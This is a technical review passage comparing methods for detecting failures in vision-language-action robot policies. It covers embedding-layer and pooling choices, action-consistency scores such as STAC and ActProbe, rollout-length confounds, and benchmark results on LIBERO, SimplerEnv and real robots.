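Testing a frozen general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2 would help to separate the two explanations. With either encoder, the detector doesn't have to learn to process images, but only the policy's encoder was trained to choose the robot's actions. If the general-purpose encoder did as well as the policy's, the advantage would come from having a trained encoder at all. If it did clearly worse, training on the task would probably matter.

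The FIPER paper predicts that the detector will work on VLAs because it operates on observation embeddings. But a VLA has no single observation embedding like the one in a small diffusion policy. An engineer would first have to choose a layer and a way to combine its vectors, and the experiments on small policies don't show which choices would work.

### What SAFE tuned

*SAFE* uses only the last layer and leaves combining several layers to future work. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, this layer belongs to the backbone, which produces the action tokens itself. In π0, it belongs to the action expert.

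The experimenters tuned the choice of vectors together with the learning rate and the strength of regularisation. The last column gives the number of combinations for each probe. SimplerEnv is a simulator that closely imitates two real robot set-ups, and the policy used there is an independent reproduction of π0.

| Policy and benchmark | Pooling options | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | first, last or mean over tokens | 36 |
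| π0-FAST, LIBERO | the same, before or after the final normalisation | 72 |
| π0, LIBERO | first, last or both joined, over planned actions and over flow steps | 135 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | the same, plus the mean | 192 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | mean over tokens, after normalisation | 12 |

These options can give very different vectors. At the first flow step, π0 has only random noise in place of a plan, so the vector emphasises the scene and the joint angles. By the last step the plan is nearly finished, and the vector contains more about what the robot is about to do. Concatenating the first and last vectors along both dimensions keeps all of this information but increases the number of features from 1,024 to 4,096, and a probe has to learn how to use them from the same few rollouts.

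Averaging the vectors reduces the effect of random variation between them, but also dilutes brief or local signals. Suppose a plan has 50 actions, and a problem in only the last five changes one feature by 1 at those positions. The feature's mean over the plan changes by 0.1, while its value in the last vector changes by 1.

The final normalisation in π0-FAST removes the length of the vector. For a vector $x$ with $d$ features and learned weights $g_i$, it computes

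$$\frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, normalisation maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.85, 1.13), so two vectors that were 5 apart become identical. A detector should therefore use the features from before normalisation if a failure mainly makes them larger, and from after it if their length varies for harmless reasons.

The appendix to *SAFE* identifies the best setting for each method but gives no scores for the others, so we can't tell how much better the best setting was. On the real robot, where detection was hardest, the experimenters fixed the pooling in advance without comparing alternatives.

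*VLA-FAIL* provides the best evidence that these choices matter. Using a separate Gaussian for each action position improved the feature distance, and using features from the first flow time with fixed noise improved RND. Both results are for novelty scores on individual tasks. A probe trained on failures could react differently, since it can learn to give noisy features little weight.

### Separate averages for each camera

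Podolinsky and colleagues read a single backbone layer (18 in π0.5, 16 in GR00T-N1.7) and average its vectors separately for each camera and for the instruction.

Joining separate averages preserves differences that a single average would hide. If a feature rises by 1 in the main camera's average and falls by 1 in the wrist camera's average, and both cameras have the same number of positions, the combined average doesn't change. Joining the averages also triples the number of features, so each covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis distance has nine times as many entries. The two matrices in the tests take up 302 MB, but would take up 34 MB with a single average of 2,048 features.

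Averaging within a camera still dilutes the signal from small objects. If a camera supplies 256 positions and a nut affects four of them, a change of 1 at each of those four moves the average by 0.016. The dilution is smaller if attention in the backbone has already spread information about the nut to other positions.

A weakness of the instruction average is that it almost directly identifies the task, so the probe can learn which tasks tend to fail. LIBERO-X has only about ten rollouts for each of its 218 tasks, so chance differences between tasks could mislead the probe. But leaving the instruction out could also hurt detection, because more than a third of the failures on LIBERO-X involve the wrong object, and a probe needs the instruction to determine which object is wrong. An ablation would show which effect is larger, but the published ones cover only the labels, the auxiliary outputs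 and the annotated failure times.

Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge they didn't analyse the choice of embedding systematically. They plan to add more backbones and the layers of the action expert to their dataset to find out which layers contain the failure signal that generalises best.

The results for π0.5 and GR00T don't show how the choice of layer affects detection. The probe did about equally well with both policies on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, but the policies differ in much more than the layer number, and the results varied widely between splits. Both policies also rarely fail on the original tasks, so to obtain enough failures, the experimenters took half the episodes from LIBERO-Occ, which blocks the main camera's view. A layer whose features clearly change when the camera is blocked could therefore seem good at predicting failure without reflecting anything about the robot's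 mistakes.

Comparing results across papers doesn't isolate the effect of the layer either. Podolinsky and colleagues gave the probes from *SAFE* the same backbone averages as VLA-TuG, instead of the last-layer action features that *SAFE* used for π0, so their tests compare ways of turning the same features into a score. The FIPER experiments ran logpZO on observation embeddings, while *SAFE* ran it on last-layer VLA features, so its results in the two papers come from different features as well as different tasks.

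### Readable properties and readable failure

Other papers measure which properties of a scene or movement a layer contains, such as depth in *From Recovery to Drop-off* and action-relevant detail in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*. Their results could help in choosing a layer, but these papers don't measure how well a layer's features predict failure.

A layer where one property is easy to read may still be poor for detecting failure. Suppose a probe can read the gripper's opening perfectly at layer 5 but only roughly at layer 15. A closed gripper is a failure only when it holds nothing. If layer 15 combines the opening with the position of the cup, it may be better for detecting a failed grasp.

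*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann and colleagues, 2026) study readable features in VLAs to change what the robot does. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, so that people can try to name what each entry represents. Podolinsky and colleagues note that this kind of interpretability work doesn't directly provide informative failure alarms, and that in Swann and colleagues' method a person specifies when to intervene.

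Podolinsky and colleagues' results show that a layer can support a weak alarm on a new task without reliably distinguishing the types of failure. They measured how accurately the probe identifies the type of failure at the annotated onset, so badly timed alarms don't affect the result. On LIBERO-X, the accuracy of its top prediction, averaged over failure types, was about 41% on seen tasks and 31% on new ones, compared with 14% by chance. On unseen real-robot tasks, this average was only 12%, below the 20% expected by chance, although the same probe gave somewhat better early warning than chance there. The average gives rare types the same weight as grasp failures, which make up 57% of the real-robot failures, so the probe may have correctly identified a much larger share of all failures.

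A probe can also be trained to match descriptions of the robot's current action, encoded by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Compared with a probe that only predicted failure, this raised the early-detection area on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks from 51 to 58 with π0.5 but lowered it from 55 to 44 with GR00T. These differences are within the variation between splits, so they provide no consistent evidence that making the action easier to read helps detect failure. CLIP provided a training target here, rather than image features for the detector's input.

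### Choosing a layer on familiar tasks

An engineer usually chooses a layer by testing several on held-out rollouts of seen tasks, but the results can be noisy. For π0 on LIBERO, the 140 rollouts that *SAFE* used for tuning contained about 21 failures, judging by the policy's overall success rate. With so few failures, a ROC-AUC of 77% has a standard error of about six percentage points. *SAFE* tested all 135 combinations on the same rollouts, so the differences between them are less noisy than that, but with so many combinations, the best one's lead will still tend to be partly due to luck.

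More rollouts of the same tasks would reduce the noise but wouldn't show whether the layer works on other tasks. The SimplerEnv results in *SAFE* illustrate this problem, although they compare scores rather than layers. Each detector in the table used the settings that worked best on seen tasks.

| Detector | ROC-AUC, seen tasks | ROC-AUC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.4% | 52.8% |
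| Euclidean k-NN | 89.7% | 68.4% |
| Cosine k-NN | 90.2% | 71.3% |
| logpZO | 88.8% | 74.7% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| SAFE-MLP | 89.5% | 84.8% |

All six lie within two percentage points of each other on seen tasks but are up to 32 points apart on unseen tasks. The exact order on unseen tasks is uncertain, because each split held out only one task per robot and the standard deviations range from 8 to 32 points. Even so, the size of the differences on unseen tasks could hardly have been predicted from the results on seen tasks.

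The ranking of detectors can also reverse between seen and unseen tasks. When Podolinsky and colleagues held out whole skills on LIBERO-X, the Mahalanobis baseline had the largest early-detection area on seen tasks, at 71, but the smallest of all the embedding-based detectors on unseen tasks, at 16, which is below the 20 that guessing gives.

A layer may do well only on seen tasks because its features identify the task. The reproduced π0 succeeds in 43%, 44%, 79% and 88% of rollouts on SimplerEnv's four tasks for the WidowX robot arm. A score that depended only on the task, and was higher for tasks with more failures, would reach a ROC-AUC of 73% over all four. On a single new task, it would be the same for every rollout, so its ROC-AUC would be 50%. The detectors in the table must use more than the task's identity to reach almost 90%, but a layer that makes the task easy to identify still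 has an unfair advantage when layers are selected.

Holding out tasks when choosing a layer is a better test of whether a probe will transfer to new tasks. With seven seen tasks, the engineer trains a probe for each layer on six, tests it on the seventh, and repeats this until every task has been left out once. The layer with the best average score is most likely to transfer, at least to similar tasks. Balancing successes and failures within each task, as in the real-robot data in *SAFE*, also prevents a probe from scoring better just by recognising the task. With only three seen tasks per robot, as in SimplerEnv, even leaving out each task in turn would give only a rough estimate of which layer transfers best.

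An engineer then needs to set the threshold on successful rollouts that were not used to make the choice. *SAFE* selects its settings and calibrates its thresholds on the same rollouts. A layer chosen because it gave those successes low scores will tend to score new ones a little higher, so the threshold may be too low even on seen tasks. If an engineer calibrates ten layers to 10% false alarms each and picks one using the calibration rollouts, the worst-case bound on its false-alarm rate is the sum of the ten rates, or 100%. Scores from different layers usually rise and fall together, so the real increase should be much smaller. Podolinsky and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate rollouts for validation and calibration.

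Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle to comparing every layer. The dataset that Podolinsky and colleagues released covers about 289,000 policy steps. One layer takes up 7.1 GB, at 6,144 four-byte numbers per step. All 18 layers of a backbone the size of π0's would need about 128 GB, and a probe on each layer would train in seconds.

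## Embedding scores against action-output scores

An action-output score is computed from a policy's predicted actions or their probabilities. This is useful because a misread instruction or an overlooked obstacle does no harm until it changes what the arm does. The score does not measure how unfamiliar the scene looks. It stays low in an unfamiliar kitchen if the policy follows one steady plan, and it rises when the policy's plans contradict each other from one call to the next, even if every object in view is familiar.

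Action-output scores also have practical advantages. An action is often just seven numbers, for position, orientation and gripper, so a detector has far less to learn than it would from an embedding with thousands of features. An engineer can also compute these scores when only the policy's actions are available.

The main weakness of action-output scores is that an action is right or wrong only in relation to the scene. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong bottle gets much the same scores as one that reaches for the right bottle.

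### How the action scores work

STAC, the consistency score from Agia and colleagues, samples a batch of plans at every policy call and compares it with the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. The hypothesis, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* restates, is that large differences between the batches go with later failure. One way to measure the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy,

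$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are plans from the old batch, $y$ and $y'$ are plans from the new one, and $k$ is close to 1 for nearly identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones.

For example, a robot might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. If both batches contain the two routes in equal numbers, each of the three averages is 0.5 and the result is 0. If the new batch contains only left-hand routes, the result is $0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$. If the old batch was all left and the new one is all right, the result is $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. The score therefore rises much more when the robot switches routes than when it commits to one of the two it already used.

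STAC adds up these differences over the rollout, so slight but persistent jitter eventually triggers an alarm. The threshold comes from the final totals of successful rollouts, so STAC needs no failed ones. It can't detect a policy that confidently carries out the wrong plan or whose output hardly changes. To cover those cases, the full system, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model that checks the video for progress. In tests with diffusion policies, the two detectors together caught over 97% of failures, 18% more than either did alone.

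STAC-Single takes less compute because it compares only one plan per call. In the obstacle example, it measures a large disagreement whenever the policy happens to sample a left-hand route and then a right-hand one, even if the full batches would have looked the same.

Sample variance also uses several plans, but all for the same observation, and adds up the variances of the action components. Token scores use the probabilities that OpenVLA and π0-FAST assign to their action tokens, either as the negative log-probability of the chosen token or as the entropy over all possible tokens. These scores don't reflect how different the movements are. If two tokens each have probability one half, the entropy is 1 bit whether they move the arm a millimetre apart or in opposite directions.

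Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, train a small network on two numbers from each action chunk. One is the disagreement between successive plans where they overlap,

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \frac{1}{M D}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\|p_j - q_j\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of time steps that both plans cover, $D$ is the number of components per action, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the actions that the old and the new plan assign to the $j$-th of those steps. If the old plan moves the gripper by 6 and then 8 mm over the next two steps and the new plan by 6 and 9, the disagreement is 0.5. If the new plan has −6 and −8, it is 200. The other number is the length of the whole chunk treated as one vector, which is large when the policy calls for large movements. It measures movement only if the action components are displacements or speeds. If they are target joint angles, it depends on the arm's pose instead.

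ActProbe's network also receives the elapsed fraction of the time limit and an embedding of the task description. It has about 24,000 parameters, compared with 6.6 million for VLA-TuG, the backbone probe of Podolinsky and colleagues. Like the probes in *SAFE*, it trains on rollouts labelled as successes and failures.

### Simulated tasks in *SAFE*

*SAFE* has the broadest comparison of the two families. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, averaged over three random splits into seen and unseen tasks. STAC can't score OpenVLA, whose one-step plans never overlap, and token-based scores can't be computed for π0, which has no action tokens.

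| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average | Average without OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From embeddings* | | | | | | |
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| Cosine k-NN | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| logpZO | 52.9% | 83.1% | 73.2% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
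| RND | 46.9% | 81.6% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| *From actions* | | | | | | |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Action variance | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| STAC, ten plans | – | 85.3% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Least likely token | 53.8% | 69.4% | – | – | 61.6% | – |

The published averages cover different benchmarks, so ranking the detectors by them is misleading. On the three benchmarks that STAC-Single can score, cosine k-NN is 1.8 points ahead of it and logpZO is 3.3 points ahead. STAC-Single's published average matches cosine k-NN's and is almost three points above logpZO's because it leaves out OpenVLA, on which most detectors do badly.

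No method scores highest on every benchmark. STAC scores highest for π0-FAST, whose failures on LIBERO are mostly unstable swings of the arm, and action variance scores highest for π0 on LIBERO. SAFE-MLP leads the full average because of its results on OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. Its 4.1-point lead over cosine k-NN is smaller than either method's standard deviation on any single benchmark, which ranges from 5 to 17 points. Part of that spread arises because some tasks are harder for every detector, so the difference between the two methods should be less noisy than their individual results, but it is based on only three task splits.

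The action scores could probably do better than this. The original STAC samples 256 plans, but VLAs are slow to sample. Even sampling ten plans instead of one made a π0 call take 1.5 times as long and a π0-FAST call 2.2 times as long. With so few plans, the estimated discrepancy is noisy, which may be why the single-plan version did much better on two of the three benchmarks.

Action variance sums components in different units, and the gripper component evidently dominates the sum. The variance of the gripper command alone gives a ROC-AUC within 1.4 points of that for the whole action on every benchmark. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the sampled plans agree on opening or closing the gripper. For π0-FAST, the variance of the position components reached 80.0%, more than five points above the total. For π0 on LIBERO, however, it reached only 54.7%, so rescaling the components might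 help with one policy and hurt with another.

### The real Franka arm

Every detector did worse on the real robot. The policy was π0-FAST, and the figures are averages over five splits of the 13 tasks.

| Score | ROC-AUC, seen tasks | ROC-AUC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Euclidean k-NN | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| Cosine k-NN | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77.3% | 58.7% |
| Highest token entropy | 59.2% | 53.5% |
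| logpZO | 64.4% | 52.2% |
| RND | 62.0% | 45.8% |
| STAC-Single | 45.2% | 38.0% |

On the real robot, SAFE-MLP scores 14 points above chance on unseen tasks, half its lead in simulation. The embedding scores beat the action scores in this test, but the experimenters left out every method that needs several plans because it would slow the robot down. The only action scores compared were therefore STAC-Single and the token scores.

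STAC-Single's 38% means that successful rollouts usually had the higher peak in disagreement. This may be because every rollout of a task ran for the same number of steps. Once the robot has put the lid on the pot, the policy has nothing left to do, and its plans may start to vary. When the arm is stuck above the pot, the policy can produce nearly the same plan over and over. If this is the reason, scoring only the steps before the task was finished would raise STAC-Single's result. But successful rollouts would then be shorter than failed ones, which causes a different problem.

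### When rollout length reveals the outcome

Failed LIBERO rollouts last longer than successful ones, so a score can appear to predict failure even if it contains no information about it. Suppose a successful rollout has 20 policy calls, a failed one has 40, and the score at each call is random noise. The highest of the 60 scores is equally likely to occur at any call, so it has a 40/60 chance of belonging to the failed rollout. Comparing the rollouts by their highest scores therefore gives a ROC-AUC of 67%.

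A running total gains even more. If the noise is always positive, the total over 40 calls will nearly always exceed the total over 20, and the ROC-AUC approaches 100%. STAC and SAFE-MLP both use running totals, so they would benefit more from an uncorrected comparison than a score computed separately at each step would.

*SAFE* removes this advantage by cutting runs to equal length. With 20 calls on each side, the noise in the example scores 50%, as it should. But a detector then gets credit only for signs of trouble in the first 20 calls. If the robot drops the pot at call 30, the drop no longer counts. This favours scores that respond to a difficult task or starting scene over scores that respond to a visible mistake, so the LIBERO figures are weak evidence of how well either family detects a failure in progress.

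One could keep the later steps by comparing each failed rollout at a given step only with the successful ones still running at that step. The late comparisons would then overrepresent slow successes, but elapsed time would no longer separate the two groups.

### ActProbe's own tests

Huang and colleagues conclude that action-output scores predict failure better than embedding scores, the opposite of what *SAFE* found. They used LIBERO-10 and RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and trained on 50 rollouts per task. To measure early detection, they compared rollouts by the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. The table shows the resulting ROC-AUC on unseen tasks.

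| Score | π0, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, RoboCasa | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 71.4% | 73.8% | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| STAC-Single | 65.2% | – | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| SAFE-MLP | 58.9% | 67.9% | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 59.2% | 55.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Cosine k-NN | 57.2% | 42.0% | 70.3% | 44.4% |

ActProbe's average is 9 points above SAFE-MLP's. On seen tasks the two are only about one point apart, which fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that embeddings mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a probe can rely on details of the training tasks. STAC-Single, which isn't trained, beat both *SAFE* probes on two of the three policies it can score.

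Rollout length may have affected these numbers. A failed rollout that runs to the 500-step limit has a first quarter of 125 steps, while a successful one that ends after 260 steps has a first quarter of 65. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, so it could give the failed rollout a higher score just because its first quarter is longer. SAFE-MLP's running total would also benefit from the extra steps, so it isn't clear which method this favours.

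ActProbe is not purely an action score, because it also relies on the task description. In one test, Huang and colleagues trained a separate ActProbe on each of five categories of RoboCasa tasks. The average ROC-AUC works out to 76.8% with the correct description, 67.3% with none, and 65.7% for SAFE-MLP, so most of ActProbe's lead in that test depends on the description. With a description from an unrelated category, ROC-AUC fell from 83.0% to 49.1% for opening doors and drawers, and from 82.3% to 40.0% for coffee-making. Presumably the network has to know the task to judge whether a movement is too large, since a wide swing of the arm is normal when opening a cupboard but not when placing a cup.

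An ablation on π0.5 suggests that ActProbe's network adds little. On unseen tasks, the mean squared difference between resampled plans, which needs no training, scored 68.4%, compared with 72.1% for the full ActProbe and 71.0% for a reproduction of FIPER, which combines action entropy with novelty.

Action scores have the advantage that they can transfer from one policy to another. An ActProbe trained on GR00T's rollouts reached 58% to 70% on π0.5, depending on the task type. A probe on embeddings generally can't transfer this way, because each policy has its own feature space.

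Transfer to a real robot went less well. The experimenters tested a probe trained on a simulated Franka arm on a humanoid doing two picking tasks, with 12 rollouts per task. ActProbe classified 6 rollouts correctly on the first task and 5 on the second, SAFE-MLP 2 and 3, and STAC-Single 0 and 1. ActProbe did best, but for any set of 12 rollouts, either always raising an alarm or never raising one is right at least 6 times. These results are therefore no evidence that any of the detectors would be useful on that robot.

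### Alarms before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues compared how well the two families of scores raise an alarm before the annotated onset of failure. Their measure is the early-detection area, on which a perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 20. It covers only false-alarm rates up to 40%, because a detector with more false alarms would be impractical. The table gives the areas for unseen tasks.

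| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
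| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – |

VLA-TuG leads in four of the six settings. SAFE-LSTM beats it on LIBERO-10 with GR00T, and both *SAFE* probes are slightly ahead of it on new LIBERO-X tasks. VLA-TuG's leads on the real robot and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 are well within the variation between splits. Its clearest lead is on new skills, where it is 9 points ahead of SAFE-LSTM.

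The Mahalanobis distance can beat a trained probe on familiar tasks. On seen LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5, it had an area of 85.7, compared with 75.1 for VLA-TuG. But it depends heavily on familiarity. On new LIBERO-X skills, it fell from 71.2 to 15.9, while VLA-TuG fell from 67.8 to 39.0 and STAC hardly changed, from 24.6 to 21.5. STAC doesn't overfit to the seen tasks, but it was close to guessing on both the seen tasks and the new skills.

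In every simulated setting, both *SAFE* probes did better than ActProbe, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that many LIBERO-X failures involve the wrong object, which the robot can reach for with smooth and consistent movements. An embedding that combines the scene with the instruction might still reveal such a mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because with GR00T on LIBERO-10, only 2% of failures involved the wrong object and STAC still scored below 20.

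Another possible reason is that ActProbe uses elapsed time, which this measure penalises. For example, a detector could raise an alarm after 18 seconds in every rollout still running. If 30% of successful rollouts last longer than that, its false-alarm rate is 30%. If failed rollouts run to the time limit, it catches all of them, but if only 20% of them have their mistake after 18 seconds, its early detection rate is just 20%, which is worse than guessing. ActProbe's scores would show the same pattern if it learned from whole-rollout labels that long rollouts tend to fail, which would help explain its areas of 13.6 and 13.9. Training a version without the time input would test this explanation.

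STAC and ActProbe have no results for the real robot, the only hardware setting, because the experimenters hadn't saved the action chunks. Embedding scores can therefore be compared only with each other there.

### The same policy in three papers

*FailureSpot* provides a comparison by a third group with no stake in *SAFE* or ActProbe. All three papers include π0 on LIBERO-10, so their results for unseen tasks can be compared.

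| Results from | Part of the rollout | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | up to the shortest rollout's length | 73.3% | 69.4% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | first quarter | 58.9% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| *FailureSpot* | no cut mentioned | 67.7% | 64.2% | 69.5% |

ActProbe leads SAFE-MLP by 12.5 points in its own paper but by only 1.8 in *FailureSpot*. SAFE-MLP beats STAC-Single in two of the papers and trails it in the one that looks only at the first quarter of each rollout. The three tests also differ in their training data and task splits, and *FailureSpot* uses only three training tasks. Since *FailureSpot* doesn't mention a correction for rollout length, its figures for whole rollouts may be too high, especially for scores that grow with time.

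*FailureSpot* also measures how well each score separates failing steps from normal ones. On this measure, ActProbe reached 55.4% for π0 on unseen tasks, compared with 76.6% for SAFE-MLP, even though ActProbe was slightly better at predicting which rollouts would fail.

With π0-FAST, by contrast, the untrained STAC-Single reached 83.9% on single steps, above SAFE-MLP's 81.9% and close to the 85.8% of FailureSpot's own detector, which used human labels for each step.

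Much of this difference arises because the policies fail in different ways. When π0-FAST swings the arm about, its plans contradict each other, which consistency scores are designed to detect. When π0 repeats an unsuccessful grasp, its plans stay similar from call to call, and when OpenVLA freezes, its actions shrink to almost nothing. A rule that treats disagreement or large movements as signs of failure will miss both of these failures. A trained network such as ActProbe can learn that very small actions are also a sign of failure, but only if the training rollouts include such failures.

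FailureSpot's own detector reached 81.8% on π0, well above every score in the table. The detector takes embeddings as input, but its first rough labels come from the actions and it also used the human labels, so this result doesn't establish that embeddings work better than action outputs.

### Unequal data and adapted baselines

The detectors also differ in how they use labelled failures. *SAFE* subtracts a failure term from RND and logpZO, as it does from the distance scores, although both methods are meant to work without failed rollouts. Its results therefore don't show how well a success-only detector works on a generalist policy. STAC, action variance and the token scores use labelled failures only to choose a few settings. Some of SAFE-MLP's six-point lead over STAC-Single on the three shared benchmarks may therefore come from the labels rather than the embeddings.

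The comparison between ActProbe and SAFE-MLP is more informative because both train on labelled rollouts, though ActProbe also takes elapsed time as an input. A cleaner experiment would train one network design on the same labelled rollouts three times, with embeddings, with actions and with both. All three versions would receive the same task description and none would receive elapsed time.

The same baseline name can also refer to different detectors. *SAFE* applies logpZO to a VLA's embeddings, while Huang and colleagues apply it to sequences of actions. The two versions scored nearly the same on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, 52.9% and 52.6%, but a poor result for one is not evidence that the other will do poorly.

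Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented every baseline so that all of them used the same rollouts and, where they read embeddings, the same features. This removes many differences between papers, but reimplementing a method can put it at a disadvantage. FailureSpot has no public code, so they had to work from the description in its paper.

Each of the four papers introduces a detector and reports that it did best overall. The tests weren't necessarily unfair, since researchers tend to choose a measure that matches what they set out to build. Podolinsky and colleagues train VLA-TuG on the steps before a mistake and give credit only for alarms raised before it. Huang and colleagues want early warnings and score the first quarter of the rollout. *FailureSpot* trains on labelled steps and scores steps. An engineer who wants to stop a robot after it has dropped something would need a different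 test, one that counts prompt alarms after the mistake as successes.
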